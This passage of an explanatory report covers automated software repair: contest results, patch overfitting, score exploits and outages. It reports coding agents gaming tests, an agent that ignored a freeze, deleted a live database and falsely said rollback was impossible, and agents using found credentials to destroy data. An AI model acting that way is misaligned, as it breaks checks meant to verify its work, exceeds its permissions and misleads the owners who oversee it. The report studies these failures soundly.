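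Nobody managed to patch seven of the Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops. A program that hangs leaves much less evidence than one that crashes, and the patching steps relied heavily on the crash report to locate the flaw.

### Why several systems stopped working

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether a system kept running, and they warn that the ranking is therefore weak evidence of whose patching methods were best.

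The final had seven phases. Trail of Bits' system was competitive until the third, then almost stopped scoring, and Theori's did the same after the fourth. The likely trigger was a Wireshark task in the third phase. Compiling Wireshark's 47 test programs took about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that didn't manage its disks carefully. Theori's system may have made the problem worse by not cleaning up after earlier tasks, since its records show activity on first-phase tasks during the third phase.

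Lacrosse's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs, all for the same flaw, before the machine that assigned work to all the others ran out of memory. The system never recovered. The system built by 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs, after Team Atlanta's, but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code. Shellphish's system had the wrong budget setting for its language models.

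Even the winner, Team Atlanta's system, did no useful work on any task based on POI, a Java library for office documents. It kept sending heartbeats, the regular messages that show a program is still running, so a supervisor that checked only for heartbeats would not have detected the failure. The system also failed to patch a Wireshark flaw that one of its own agents could fix under laboratory conditions, because it allowed 30 minutes per flaw and compiling Wireshark took most of that time.

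Zhang and colleagues call several of these diagnoses hypotheses because the teams chose which records to upload. But most of the failures Zhang and colleagues could identify were ordinary engineering problems with disks, memory, budgets and timeouts. They estimate that a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Mayhem won in 2016 despite crashing, but a system that stopped in 2025 earned nothing on the tasks that followed and left their flaws unpatched.

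The managing system failed when one unusually large project filled the disk, but the software it managed was unharmed. This may be the more useful finding for anyone planning to leave such a system unattended, because its makers can test thousands of patches beforehand without learning how the system handles a full disk.

### The same flaws with newer agents

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already several months old when the contest ended. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, researchers from the winning team gave the same 63 flaws to ten newer combinations of coding agent and language model. Each agent had up to three attempts per flaw and saw the error messages from any failed check. The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

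| | Flaws correctly patched, of 63 | Share of plausible patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, model of early 2025 | 33 | 62% |
| Weakest combination, 2026 | about 36 | about 60% |
| Best combination, 2026 | about 45 | about 80% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the 2025 result pools three runs, while each 2026 combination of model and agent ran only once. Newer models have appeared since February, so the best rate today may well be higher.

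Even with the best combination, one in five plausible patches was still wrong. Mechanical Phish withdrew a similar share of its patches in 2016 (22%), but it could identify them from the availability scores. The wrong patches in 2026 had already passed the project's tests and stopped the known crash, so rerunning those checks would give no reason to roll them back.

The researchers sorted 145 wrong patches by type of error, counting some patches under more than one type. The most common error, with 55 entries, was changing the program's normal behaviour. For instance, several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but made the function return early when the check failed, which skipped work that still needed doing. Another 38 entries were for patches that treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the mistake was a miscalculated length. In 28 entries, the agent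 found the right defect but added too weak a safeguard.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It examined 319 patches that language models had written for 64 Java flaws, and scored each from 0 to 1 on function (whether the program kept its functions) and security (whether the flaw was gone). The patches mostly kept the program working but left the flaw in place, averaging 0.83 for function and 0.25 for security. Just over half took a fundamentally wrong approach.

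The two results are consistent because the teams examined different sets of patches. Team Atlanta's reviewers classified only patches that had already stopped the crash, which excluded most of the failures that *Why LLMs Fail* recorded. Automatic checks are good at rejecting patches that don't work at all, so unintended changes in behaviour make up a larger share of the failures among patches that pass.

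Team Atlanta also tried to reduce the errors by having several agents patch the same flaw. A language model then chose among the patches that had passed the checks, without running further tests. The chosen patches were generally at least as good as the best single agent's. Three candidates were enough, and adding more didn't reliably help. The researchers suggest that a sound repair is easier to recognize when compared with one that merely suppresses the crash. But the method can't help if every candidate contains the same mistake, and many of the agents did make the same mistake about Wireshark's packet lengths.

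### What maintainers have accepted

Outside contests, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into its code. A merge is better evidence than a passed test because maintainers usually know what the program is meant to do. Companies that build patching tools have published many figures, but hardly any are acceptance rates.

Google DeepMind's patching agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*). Besides running tests, it fuzzes the patched program, compares its behaviour with the original's, and uses a language model to check whether a rewritten function still does the same job. If that last check fails, the agent revises the patch. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the researchers held back or how many the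 maintainers refused, so the 72 fixes don't show the agent's success rate.

By July 2026, Google was attaching CodeMender's patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free service that fuzzes open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) limits this to memory errors in C and C++, where a crashing input already proves that the flaw is real. Google's engineers were still reading each patch. Kilian and Ingram call this review a temporary measure for the trial period, but give no error rate to show when it could safely end.

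OpenAI renamed its security agent from Aardvark to Codex Security in March 2026, according to an update to the company's *Introducing Aardvark*. The agent scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems, according to The Hacker News (2026). These figures do not show how many of its fixes people used.

The fullest account of patches comes from Patch the Planet, a joint programme of OpenAI and Trail of Bits. In June 2026, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 merged patches. A later running tally by Trail of Bits covers 72 codebases:

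| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems reported | 2,055 |
| Still waiting for a patch | 1,376 |
| Patches written | 679 |
| Patches merged | 472 |
| Patches still open | 207 |

Maintainers had merged 70% of the patches. The 679 patches counted were all either merged or still open, so either maintainers had rejected none or the count omits rejected patches. If it omits them, 70% overstates the acceptance rate.

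The patches are also joint work by models and experienced engineers. OpenAI writes that Trail of Bits' engineers reviewed every security problem by hand before reporting it, because the models produce many false alarms, and that the engineers also develop the patches. One maintainer said the patches "only needed minor tweaks on our side". This is encouraging for models working with experts, but we can't infer from it how the same models would do alone.

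Anthropic's figures count a flaw as patched when a patch lands after the company reports it, whoever wrote the patch. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been fixed, according to its public dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). The dashboard later gave 421 as patched, although VulnCheck found only 202 marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed list. Even a high share of patched flaws wouldn't show that a model can write good repairs, and a low share may simply mean that maintainers haven't dealt with the reports yet.

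Google's Chrome team runs perhaps the largest operation of this kind. It fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, according to AppSec Santa (2026). One agent proposes several patches, another picks one, and others write tests for it before a developer reviews the result. AppSec Santa notes that the team didn't publish how many fixes it later withdrew or how many broke something else. Without those counts, nobody outside Google can tell whether Chrome's patches are better than Team Atlanta's, of which reviewers rejected one in five.

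## Why can a patch pass every check and still be wrong?

A repair system tries changes until one passes its check, then treats the pass as evidence that the change is right. That evidence would be fairly good if somebody had written the patch without regard to the check. It is much weaker when the system has discarded every candidate that failed, because some wrong patches pass by luck and the search keeps them.

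A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a search covers $C$ correct patches, which always pass, and $W$ wrong ones, each with a chance $s$ of passing. The share of plausible patches that are correct is then roughly

$$\frac{C}{C + sW}$$

If a search produces one correct patch and 10,000 wrong ones, and the tests reject 99.9% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong patches pass alongside the correct one. Better tests reduce the fraction of wrong patches that pass, but a longer search usually produces more wrong patches.

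Many tools also try small changes first, and the smallest change that removes a failure is often a deletion. Suppose a shop's checkout crashes when a customer enters an expired discount code, and the test for that crash is the only one that involves discounts. A patch that removes discounts from the checkout would pass every test. A tool can make that patch without knowing anything about discounts, but a proper repair has to settle what should happen when a code has expired.

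### Early tools mostly deleted code

GenProg, one of the best-known early repair tools, copied and deleted pieces of a program and kept the variants that passed the most tests. Its developers reported patches for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi and colleagues checked those patches in 2015. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave the right output even on the tests GenProg had used. GenProg had accepted these patches because its tests were weak, with some checking only the program's exit code. It had correctly fixed 2 of the remaining 18 defects.

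Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Some removed security checks or introduced new memory errors. Qi and colleagues found much the same in two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality by deleting code, forcing an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or inserting an early return.

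| Tool | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (removes functionality only) | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others, so their more elaborate searches had gained nothing on these defects.

Adding tests can block wrong patches, but the tool must still be able to generate correct ones. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed each of GenProg's wrong patches and ran it again, it produced no patches. GenProg could generate hardly any correct patches, so in the model above, $C$ was zero or close to it for most defects. SPR, a later tool, could in principle generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, only 3 of which GenProg could have patched correctly. Prophet, another later tool, learned from successful human patches which candidates to try first, and it correctly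 fixed 14. Language models have since widened the range of possible repairs far more, which probably explains much of the improvement since 2015.

Qi and colleagues also point out that tests written for human developers may not suit a machine. A programmer asked to fix the checkout is unlikely to remove discounts, so nobody thinks to test for that.

### Patches that failed tests the tools had not seen

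Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used held-out tests, which the repair tools never saw, to measure the damage done by patches. They collected students' faulty attempts, 998 in all, at six small programs assigned in an introductory course, such as finding the median of three numbers. The instructor wrote one test suite for each program from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated a second, largely automatically, from a correct solution.

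GenProg and RSRepair (which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) repaired the programs using the instructor's tests. The median patch from each tool passed all of those tests but only 75% of the held-out ones. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was more likely to make it worse than better. This is worrying for live services, since a program already in use usually passes nearly all its tests. But the instructor's versions of these programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact rates may not apply to larger software.

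The students overfitted too, and neither tool overfitted significantly less than they did. The students couldn't see the instructor's tests, but after each submission they learned how many it had passed, and their grade depended on that number. Smith and colleagues also found that patches improved when the tests used for repair covered more of the program's behaviour.

### How teams exploited the 2016 score

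Nobody had intended GenProg to delete features. In DARPA's 2016 contest, people deliberately looked for ways around the scoring.

The organisers wanted patches that corrected the flaw itself, so they penalised extra memory and processor time to discourage generic defences. The services were so small that almost any addition would have increased their resource use by a large proportion. The organisers therefore padded each program with an embedded PDF file and code that computed a checksum over it, neither of which affected what the service did. Price and colleagues explain that teams could discover the padding while testing their systems before the final. By removing it, they saved enough memory and time to add generic defences with little penalty. Many of the patched programs used fewer resources than the originals.

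Some teams also added flaws to their own patches. One put an obvious memory error in most of its replacement programs as a decoy. The program could never reach the error on the contest's hardware, but common analysis tools handled one processor instruction differently, so the error appeared reachable when they were used. Several opponents' systems wasted attacks on it. A security scanner would have counted the decoy as a new vulnerability, even though it was an effective defence. Other teams inserted back doors in case a rival copied their patches, but no rival did.

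The attack rules had loopholes as well. A failed attack carried no penalty, so one team's system made random guesses at the secret data, and one was right. Another team's attacks first stole the data, which earned the points, and then put the victim's program into an infinite loop to slow down the victim's other services. The organisers didn't measure whether this worked.

The qualifying round had a different weakness. It counted any input that crashed a program as proof of a flaw, so a patch could have blocked that proof by making the program exit normally just before the crash, without fixing the flaw. The functionality tests would have caught such a patch only if one of them had followed the same path through the program.

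As far as Price and colleagues report, people devised all these tricks and built them into the machines, which then applied them without help to programs nobody on the team had seen. The contest is therefore evidence of what designers do when they can exploit a score, while GenProg's own search produced its deletions. A coding agent could go wrong in either way, since it can stumble on a bad patch or read a test and write code to match it.

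### How often coding agents fit their tests

*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Shinnar and co-workers, 2025) repeated the held-out experiment with language models on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems reported in open-source Python projects. For each task, one program wrote a patch and another wrote a test meant to reproduce the problem. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the project's hidden tests. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 176 passed the generated test and 58 of those (33.0%) failed the hidden tests. Expert reviewers rejected a larger share, 37.7% and 45.6%, of the plausible patches that two simple agents wrote for the 2025 contest's flaws. These rates are not directly comparable, because the tasks were different and reviewers can also notice errors that no hidden test covers.

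The researchers then gave Claude feedback when a patch failed the generated test, and let it revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. After revision, 22 of the 220 failures passed the generated test, but about two thirds of those 22 patches failed the hidden tests. Patches that passed only after revision were wrong about three times as often as those that passed the first time. Some of that difference would exist without overfitting to the test, because the bugs left after a first attempt are harder. But for one bug involving quotation marks, Claude called a text-replacement function three times just to produce the string the test expected.

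Hiding the test from the model didn't reliably help. Between 57% and 72% of the rescued patches still failed the hidden tests, although each figure rests on only 14 to 18 patches. Feedback that the last attempt had failed was apparently enough to lead the model to a narrow fix. Feedback still helped overall, with a net gain of four solved tasks for Claude. Claude appeared to solve seven more, but one of those had already been solved, and two other tasks went from solved to unsolved.

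In these experiments the models rarely changed the test. Of Claude's 22 rescued cases with the test visible, 18 involved changes only to the code, 3 only to the test, and 1 to both. But Ahmed and Shinnar cite a study by Baker and colleagues, who found that rewarding a model for completing repair tasks could teach it to disable tests instead of repairing code.

A failed hidden test doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the problem or knowingly wrote code to fit the visible test. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures the second more cleanly by changing the tests so that they contradict the task. If the description implies that $f(2)$ is 4, for instance, the altered test may require 5. No program can satisfy both, so an agent that passes must have put the test ahead of the description. This doesn't prove bad intent, because a programmer might reasonably decide that the description is out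 of date, but the agent should then at least report the conflict.

Auditors can also look for signs of gaming in the code. The checklist in *TestJack* (2026) includes expected answers copied from the tests, `if` branches for exactly the inputs that the tests use, and code that checks whether a test is running. A subtler trick on the list is to turn every failure into the error that a test expects. To investigate a suspicious branch, the auditor changes the input slightly and sees whether the program still works. *TestJack* treats an agent's written remarks, such as "let me just make the test pass", only as supporting evidence.

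Agents often write their own tests, and these can be weak even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. *SWE Atlas* (2026) assesses such tests by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the tests fail. In one task, the researchers replaced a mail-handling function with `return 0`. A test written by GPT-5.4 still passed because it used messages the program had already seen, for which zero was the correct result. Agents mostly tested what a function should do and rarely what should stay unchanged. Tests like that would miss the most common error in Team Atlanta's 2026 review, a change to the program's normal behaviour. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave six coding agents detailed specifications for 165 applications and also found that the agents could implement specifications they couldn't test properly.

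### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by five language models, without telling them who or what had written each one (METR, 2026). All but 31 had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. METR concluded that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the patches that passed.

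That estimate allows for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it.

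Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style, so the rejected half includes patches that did not overfit. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the objections.

A patch can behave correctly and still be unacceptable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the software company Cognition that uses criteria written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. One task asked for a single function through which a program would print all its warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would affect only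 the first line of these warnings. The maintainer's criteria ruled this out, and no test of the program's present output could have detected it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and an acceptable one can still lose marks for quality, so the share of acceptable patches is at least as high as the score and possibly much higher. METR's study applied both tests and maintainer review to the same patches, so it compares the two more directly, but its newest model dates from 2025.

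Tests can also reject correct patches, for example by requiring an exact error message that the task never mentioned. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model couldn't reliably solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that would reject some correct solutions. METR found that tests rejected a valid patch in only one of 27 issues. The two results measure different things, because a test can be too strict even if the patch that failed it was also wrong.

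*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that 61% of the patches that had failed only the benchmark's own tests passed after a language model loosened the suspect tests. Overly strict tests are a hazard for unattended repair as well as for benchmarks, because a system that discards the right patch and keeps searching is more likely to accept an overfitting patch.

### How well the remedies work

Extra tests help only if their expected outputs are correct. In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) explain that a patch can overfit by leaving part of the fault in place or by breaking something that used to work. They generated tests by recording what the faulty program did, discarded those that conflicted with the developers' tests, and used the rest to guide repair. This reduced new breakage for 16 of the 19 bugs where it had occurred. It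 barely helped with incomplete fixes, because the recorded outputs are wrong for inputs that trigger the fault.

Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, avoided that problem by generating tests from the human developers' fixes. With about 4.5 million tests, they caught 274 of 381 overfitting patches (72%) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct ones. They also showed that 10 patches other researchers had judged correct were wrong. This is a good way to evaluate repair tools, but a live system can't use it on a new fault because the method requires a correct fix to generate the tests.

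Fuzzing can expose a bad patch without a correct fix to compare it against, because a crash or an illegal memory access is nearly always wrong. Yang and colleagues (2017) used it to filter out 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%) from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. The rate could be lower today because patches written by language models may crash less often. Fuzzing for crashes can't detect a patch that makes a program silently give the wrong answer, such as the one that changed the links inside an archive.

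Testing against several proofs of vulnerability catches patches that block only one route to a flaw. In the 2025 contest, systems that did this tended to be more accurate. This complements tests recorded from the old program, which expose new breakage. Neither method shows what the program should do in a case nobody has considered.

A second model can evaluate the patch itself. In *ComPass*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to classify patches as correct or overfitting, and it classified 88% of the 2,274 patches in their data correctly. Suppose such a model is wrong 12% of the time on both good and bad patches, and 20% of the patches it receives are bad. Only about 3% of the patches it accepts will be bad, but it will also reject 12% of the good ones.

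That gain largely disappears if the repair system can keep trying until the judge accepts a patch. If every attempt is wrong and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad patches gets through is $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. Real mistakes are probably correlated, which would slow this down, but a system that learns from each rejection could find the judge's weak spots faster than by chance. Held-out tests have the same problem, because they stop being held out once their results guide the next attempt. A system should limit retries or keep some tests for a single final decision.

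In 2016, DARPA told teams how much extra memory and time they could use without penalty, but kept secret how steeply the penalty rose beyond that. Team Shellphish described "an astonishing amount of uncertainty regarding patching". The secrecy didn't stop Shellphish from adapting to the score, because it used DARPA's practice games to estimate the formula and adjusted its patches to fit. Trail of Bits had optimised for the wrong resource in the qualifying round and missed the final. Price and colleagues concluded that they should have stated clearly what they were measuring. They had hoped the penalty would steer teams towards targeted patches, which could only work if the teams understood it.

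An operator can tell the makers of a repair system that processor time counts, and how heavily each increase is penalised, while keeping the test inputs private. Private inputs make it harder to memorise answers, but if the rule is hidden too, it misleads even people who are trying to do what the operator wants.

Price and colleagues also advise organisers to look for ways to exploit their own scoring rule before anyone else does. They suggest working out the score of a team that does nothing, one that only defends, one that only attacks, and one that acts at random. Similar exercises led them to give zero in the qualifying round to patches that blocked no attack, and to penalise downtime in the final. They also considered that a team might register fake rivals whose attacks it already knew how to block, so they gave less weight to competitors' attacks.

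FrontierCode applies the same idea to each task. The task's author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues also ask Devin, Cognition's coding agent, to look for more loopholes. They report 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. The work takes more than 40 hours per task and can still miss flaws. DARPA's organisers spent a long time looking for loopholes in their own rules, and teams still found a use for the padding.

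## How do repairs break other things, and can the damage be undone?

Once installed, a patch can damage functions, services or data unrelated to the original fault, even if it fixes that fault completely. The damage spreads in four main ways: through shared resources, untested behaviour, other software that depends on the old behaviour, and lasting changes to data.

### Four routes to collateral breakage

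Microsoft's email outage of 12 November 2026 involved both untested behaviour and shared resources. In July, the company had installed a fix on the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. The fix contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under a certain kind of load, but it affected nobody for more than three months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists the three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the gateways used for email, and North America had reached its busiest hours. Microsoft describes this combination as within normal operating limits, so a test could have reproduced it, but evidently none had.

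The shared gateways then spread the failure. When some servers stopped responding, the service automatically sent their traffic to the others. If a share $f$ of the servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries $1/(1-f)$ times its usual load, so losing half the servers doubles the load. Nearly 14% of capacity was missing at the start, so the remaining servers were carrying about 1.16 times their usual load even before the Teams traffic arrived. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding within two hours and that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft said that AI agents played no part in the outage.

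A repair can also remove something that other people's software uses. Firefox's developers once fixed a flaw in the code for a Netscape extension to the GIF image format by deleting that code, so any web page that relied on the extension lost the feature. Perkins and colleagues found that a much smaller change, resetting one negative number to zero, stopped the attack and still let Firefox display the image correctly. They suggest that human developers often prefer the drastic fix because it makes it easier to confirm that the error is gone. The AI-written patches that altered a program's normal behaviour pose the same risk to dependent software, without making the repair any easier to verify.

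A repair can permanently destroy data. On 13 April 2026, a customer of Railway, a software hosting company, had a database that wouldn't start because two storage volumes were attached at the same place. The customer deleted one to resolve the conflict, but it held the live data, according to the customer's forum post *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. A Railway employee replied in a parallel thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that a deletion sent through the company's programming interface was immediate and permanent. Railway's 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on its website.

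### How two automatic updates took DynamoDB offline

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025 began when two copies of the same updating program interfered with each other. No new patch had set it off. The resulting fault disabled the automation that should have repaired it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the failure in detail.

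DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services need. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds machines and works around broken ones, so AWS automates the updates. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

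The failure happened in six steps:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan already in use. It then ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans. A faster Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every address record.
3. The fast Enactor finished and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
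4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check from step 1 was out of date by now, so nothing stopped it.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use. Every address in DynamoDB's main record disappeared.
6. With the active plan missing, no Enactor could apply another. Engineers had to correct the records by hand.

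Each program followed its rules, and the rules worked under ordinary timing. If the slow Enactor had repeated its check at the moment of writing, it would not have overwritten the newer plan. If the clean-up had skipped any plan in use, DynamoDB would have had some outdated addresses, which is much better than none. The extra Enactors, which AWS had added for reliability, also made the conflict possible.

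The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. That removed the original fault, but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m., so most of the outage came after the fix.

Much of the delay involved EC2, the service through which AWS rents out servers. Its management software holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it through regular checks, which need DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming requests and restarted selected machines at 4:14 a.m., which cleared the queues.

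The leases were back by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network settings left newly started servers without working connections. These delays caused automatic health checks to take healthy machines out of service until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the conflict and add safeguards against incorrect plans.

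### AI agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze on changes to the live system. When Lemkin asked why, the agent wrote that it had panicked at empty query results and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. A language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

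The agent also wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. If an owner had believed the agent, they might have given up on data that was still there.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. These measures limit what a mistaken agent can reach, even if it still ignores instructions.

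A similar deletion in April 2026 led to more argument about responsibility. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies and kept its database on Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and the backups stored with it through a single command that took nine seconds. He blamed the agent, Railway's interface and an industry that he thinks promotes AI safety faster than it delivers it.

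In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token (a password for programs) in a file on the user's computer. It used the token to delete a database, which nobody had asked it to do, as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway contributed. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and Railway's set-up process hadn't made it obvious how to choose a narrower one. The delete command also went through the interface that had no recovery period, as the other customer's had earlier that month.

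The earlier customer's post doesn't mention an agent, which suggests that the missing recovery period was dangerous whoever sent the command. Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour recovery period to its programming interface. Abdelwahab notes that customers' deployment scripts had relied on the interface to carry out commands at once, so even this safeguard changes old behaviour.

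Amazon disputes that AI was at fault in another incident. In December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false".

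The two sides disagree more about what to call the incident than about what happened. Amazon told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for permission before acting, but that the engineer had broader access than expected (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed a colleague's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

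Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment. But a conventional script with too much access runs only the commands somebody wrote into it, while an agent can compose any command its access allows. Broad permissions that were harmless for years may therefore become dangerous once an agent inherits them. We can't tell from these cases whether agents cause more accidents than people do, because nobody has counted how often agents with similar access did the same work safely.

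PocketOS and Lemkin got their data back, but the victims of two later incidents reportedly did not recover all of theirs. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). In October an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season of a Swedish television show. The premiere was called off and "hundreds of days" of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*.

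### ClearView withdrew its own bad patches

ClearView, the system that patched Firefox while it was running, was built to detect and reverse some of its own bad changes. In February 2008, eleven engineers from Sparta, a security company hired by DARPA, spent four days attacking ClearView. They had its complete source code and its developers' analysis of its weaknesses. They prepared ten exploits, each an input that made an unprotected copy of Firefox run the attackers' code.

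ClearView had learned Firefox's normal behaviour from twelve web pages. Its developers had chosen pages that used the parts of the browser with known flaws, an advantage it would not have against an unknown flaw elsewhere. It also needed to encounter an attack at least four times to produce a working patch. After the first attack, it inserted code that checked the nearby invariants (the conditions that had always held in normal use) without enforcing them yet. It used the next two attacks to identify which invariants broke, and had its first patch in place for the fourth.

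One exploit used memory that Firefox had reused without clearing, which let a malicious page choose the function that the browser would call next. ClearView's first patch made Firefox call a function that it had called at that point during normal use. The second skipped the call but ran the code after it. Neither patch worked, but the third, which returned early from the surrounding function, kept Firefox running.

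Perkins and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exploits blocked | 10 of 10 |
| Exploits patched during the test | 7 |
| Exploits patched later, after changes to the set-up | 2 |
| Exploits never patched | 1 |
| Average time to a working patch | 4.9 minutes |
| Ordinary web pages used to look for side effects | 57 |
| Differences found on those pages | 0 |

Human developers took 28 days on average to write and distribute a security fix, according to a figure that Perkins and colleagues cite. But automatic protection slowed Firefox down. With all the detectors running, the browser took 22.7 seconds to load the test pages instead of 7.5, and recording its normal behaviour slowed it by a factor of about 300.

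ClearView discarded patches that crashed the browser or failed to stop the attack, but it couldn't detect when a page looked wrong. The Sparta engineers checked for this themselves, using pages that ClearView's developers hadn't seen. The 57 clean pages are therefore good evidence that the patches were mostly harmless, but they don't show that ClearView would have withdrawn a patch with a subtle side effect.

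The patches were probably harmless because each one acted only when an invariant broke, which seldom happened in ordinary browsing. A language model that rewrites a whole function changes what happens on every call to it. Perkins and colleagues also warn that their approach suits programs that can tolerate some variation in their results better than programs whose results must be exact and affect many later steps. A browser can keep working after drawing one image badly, but a payroll program that continues after setting a wrong value to zero may underpay somebody.

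ClearView was designed to protect a group of computers, and it applied its most successful patch so far to all of them, including those that nobody had attacked. This protected every computer early, but an undetected side effect would also have reached them all at once.

### How staged rollout limits the damage

A staged rollout installs a change on a small part of a system, perhaps 1% of its servers, and compares their errors and speed with those of the unchanged servers. If the measurements stay good, the operator extends the change to more of the system. If they get worse, a rollback restores the earlier version. Mechanical Phish withdrew 17 of its patches, which shows that a rollback can work without human help when breakage affects a score, although a false reading can also trigger a rollback.

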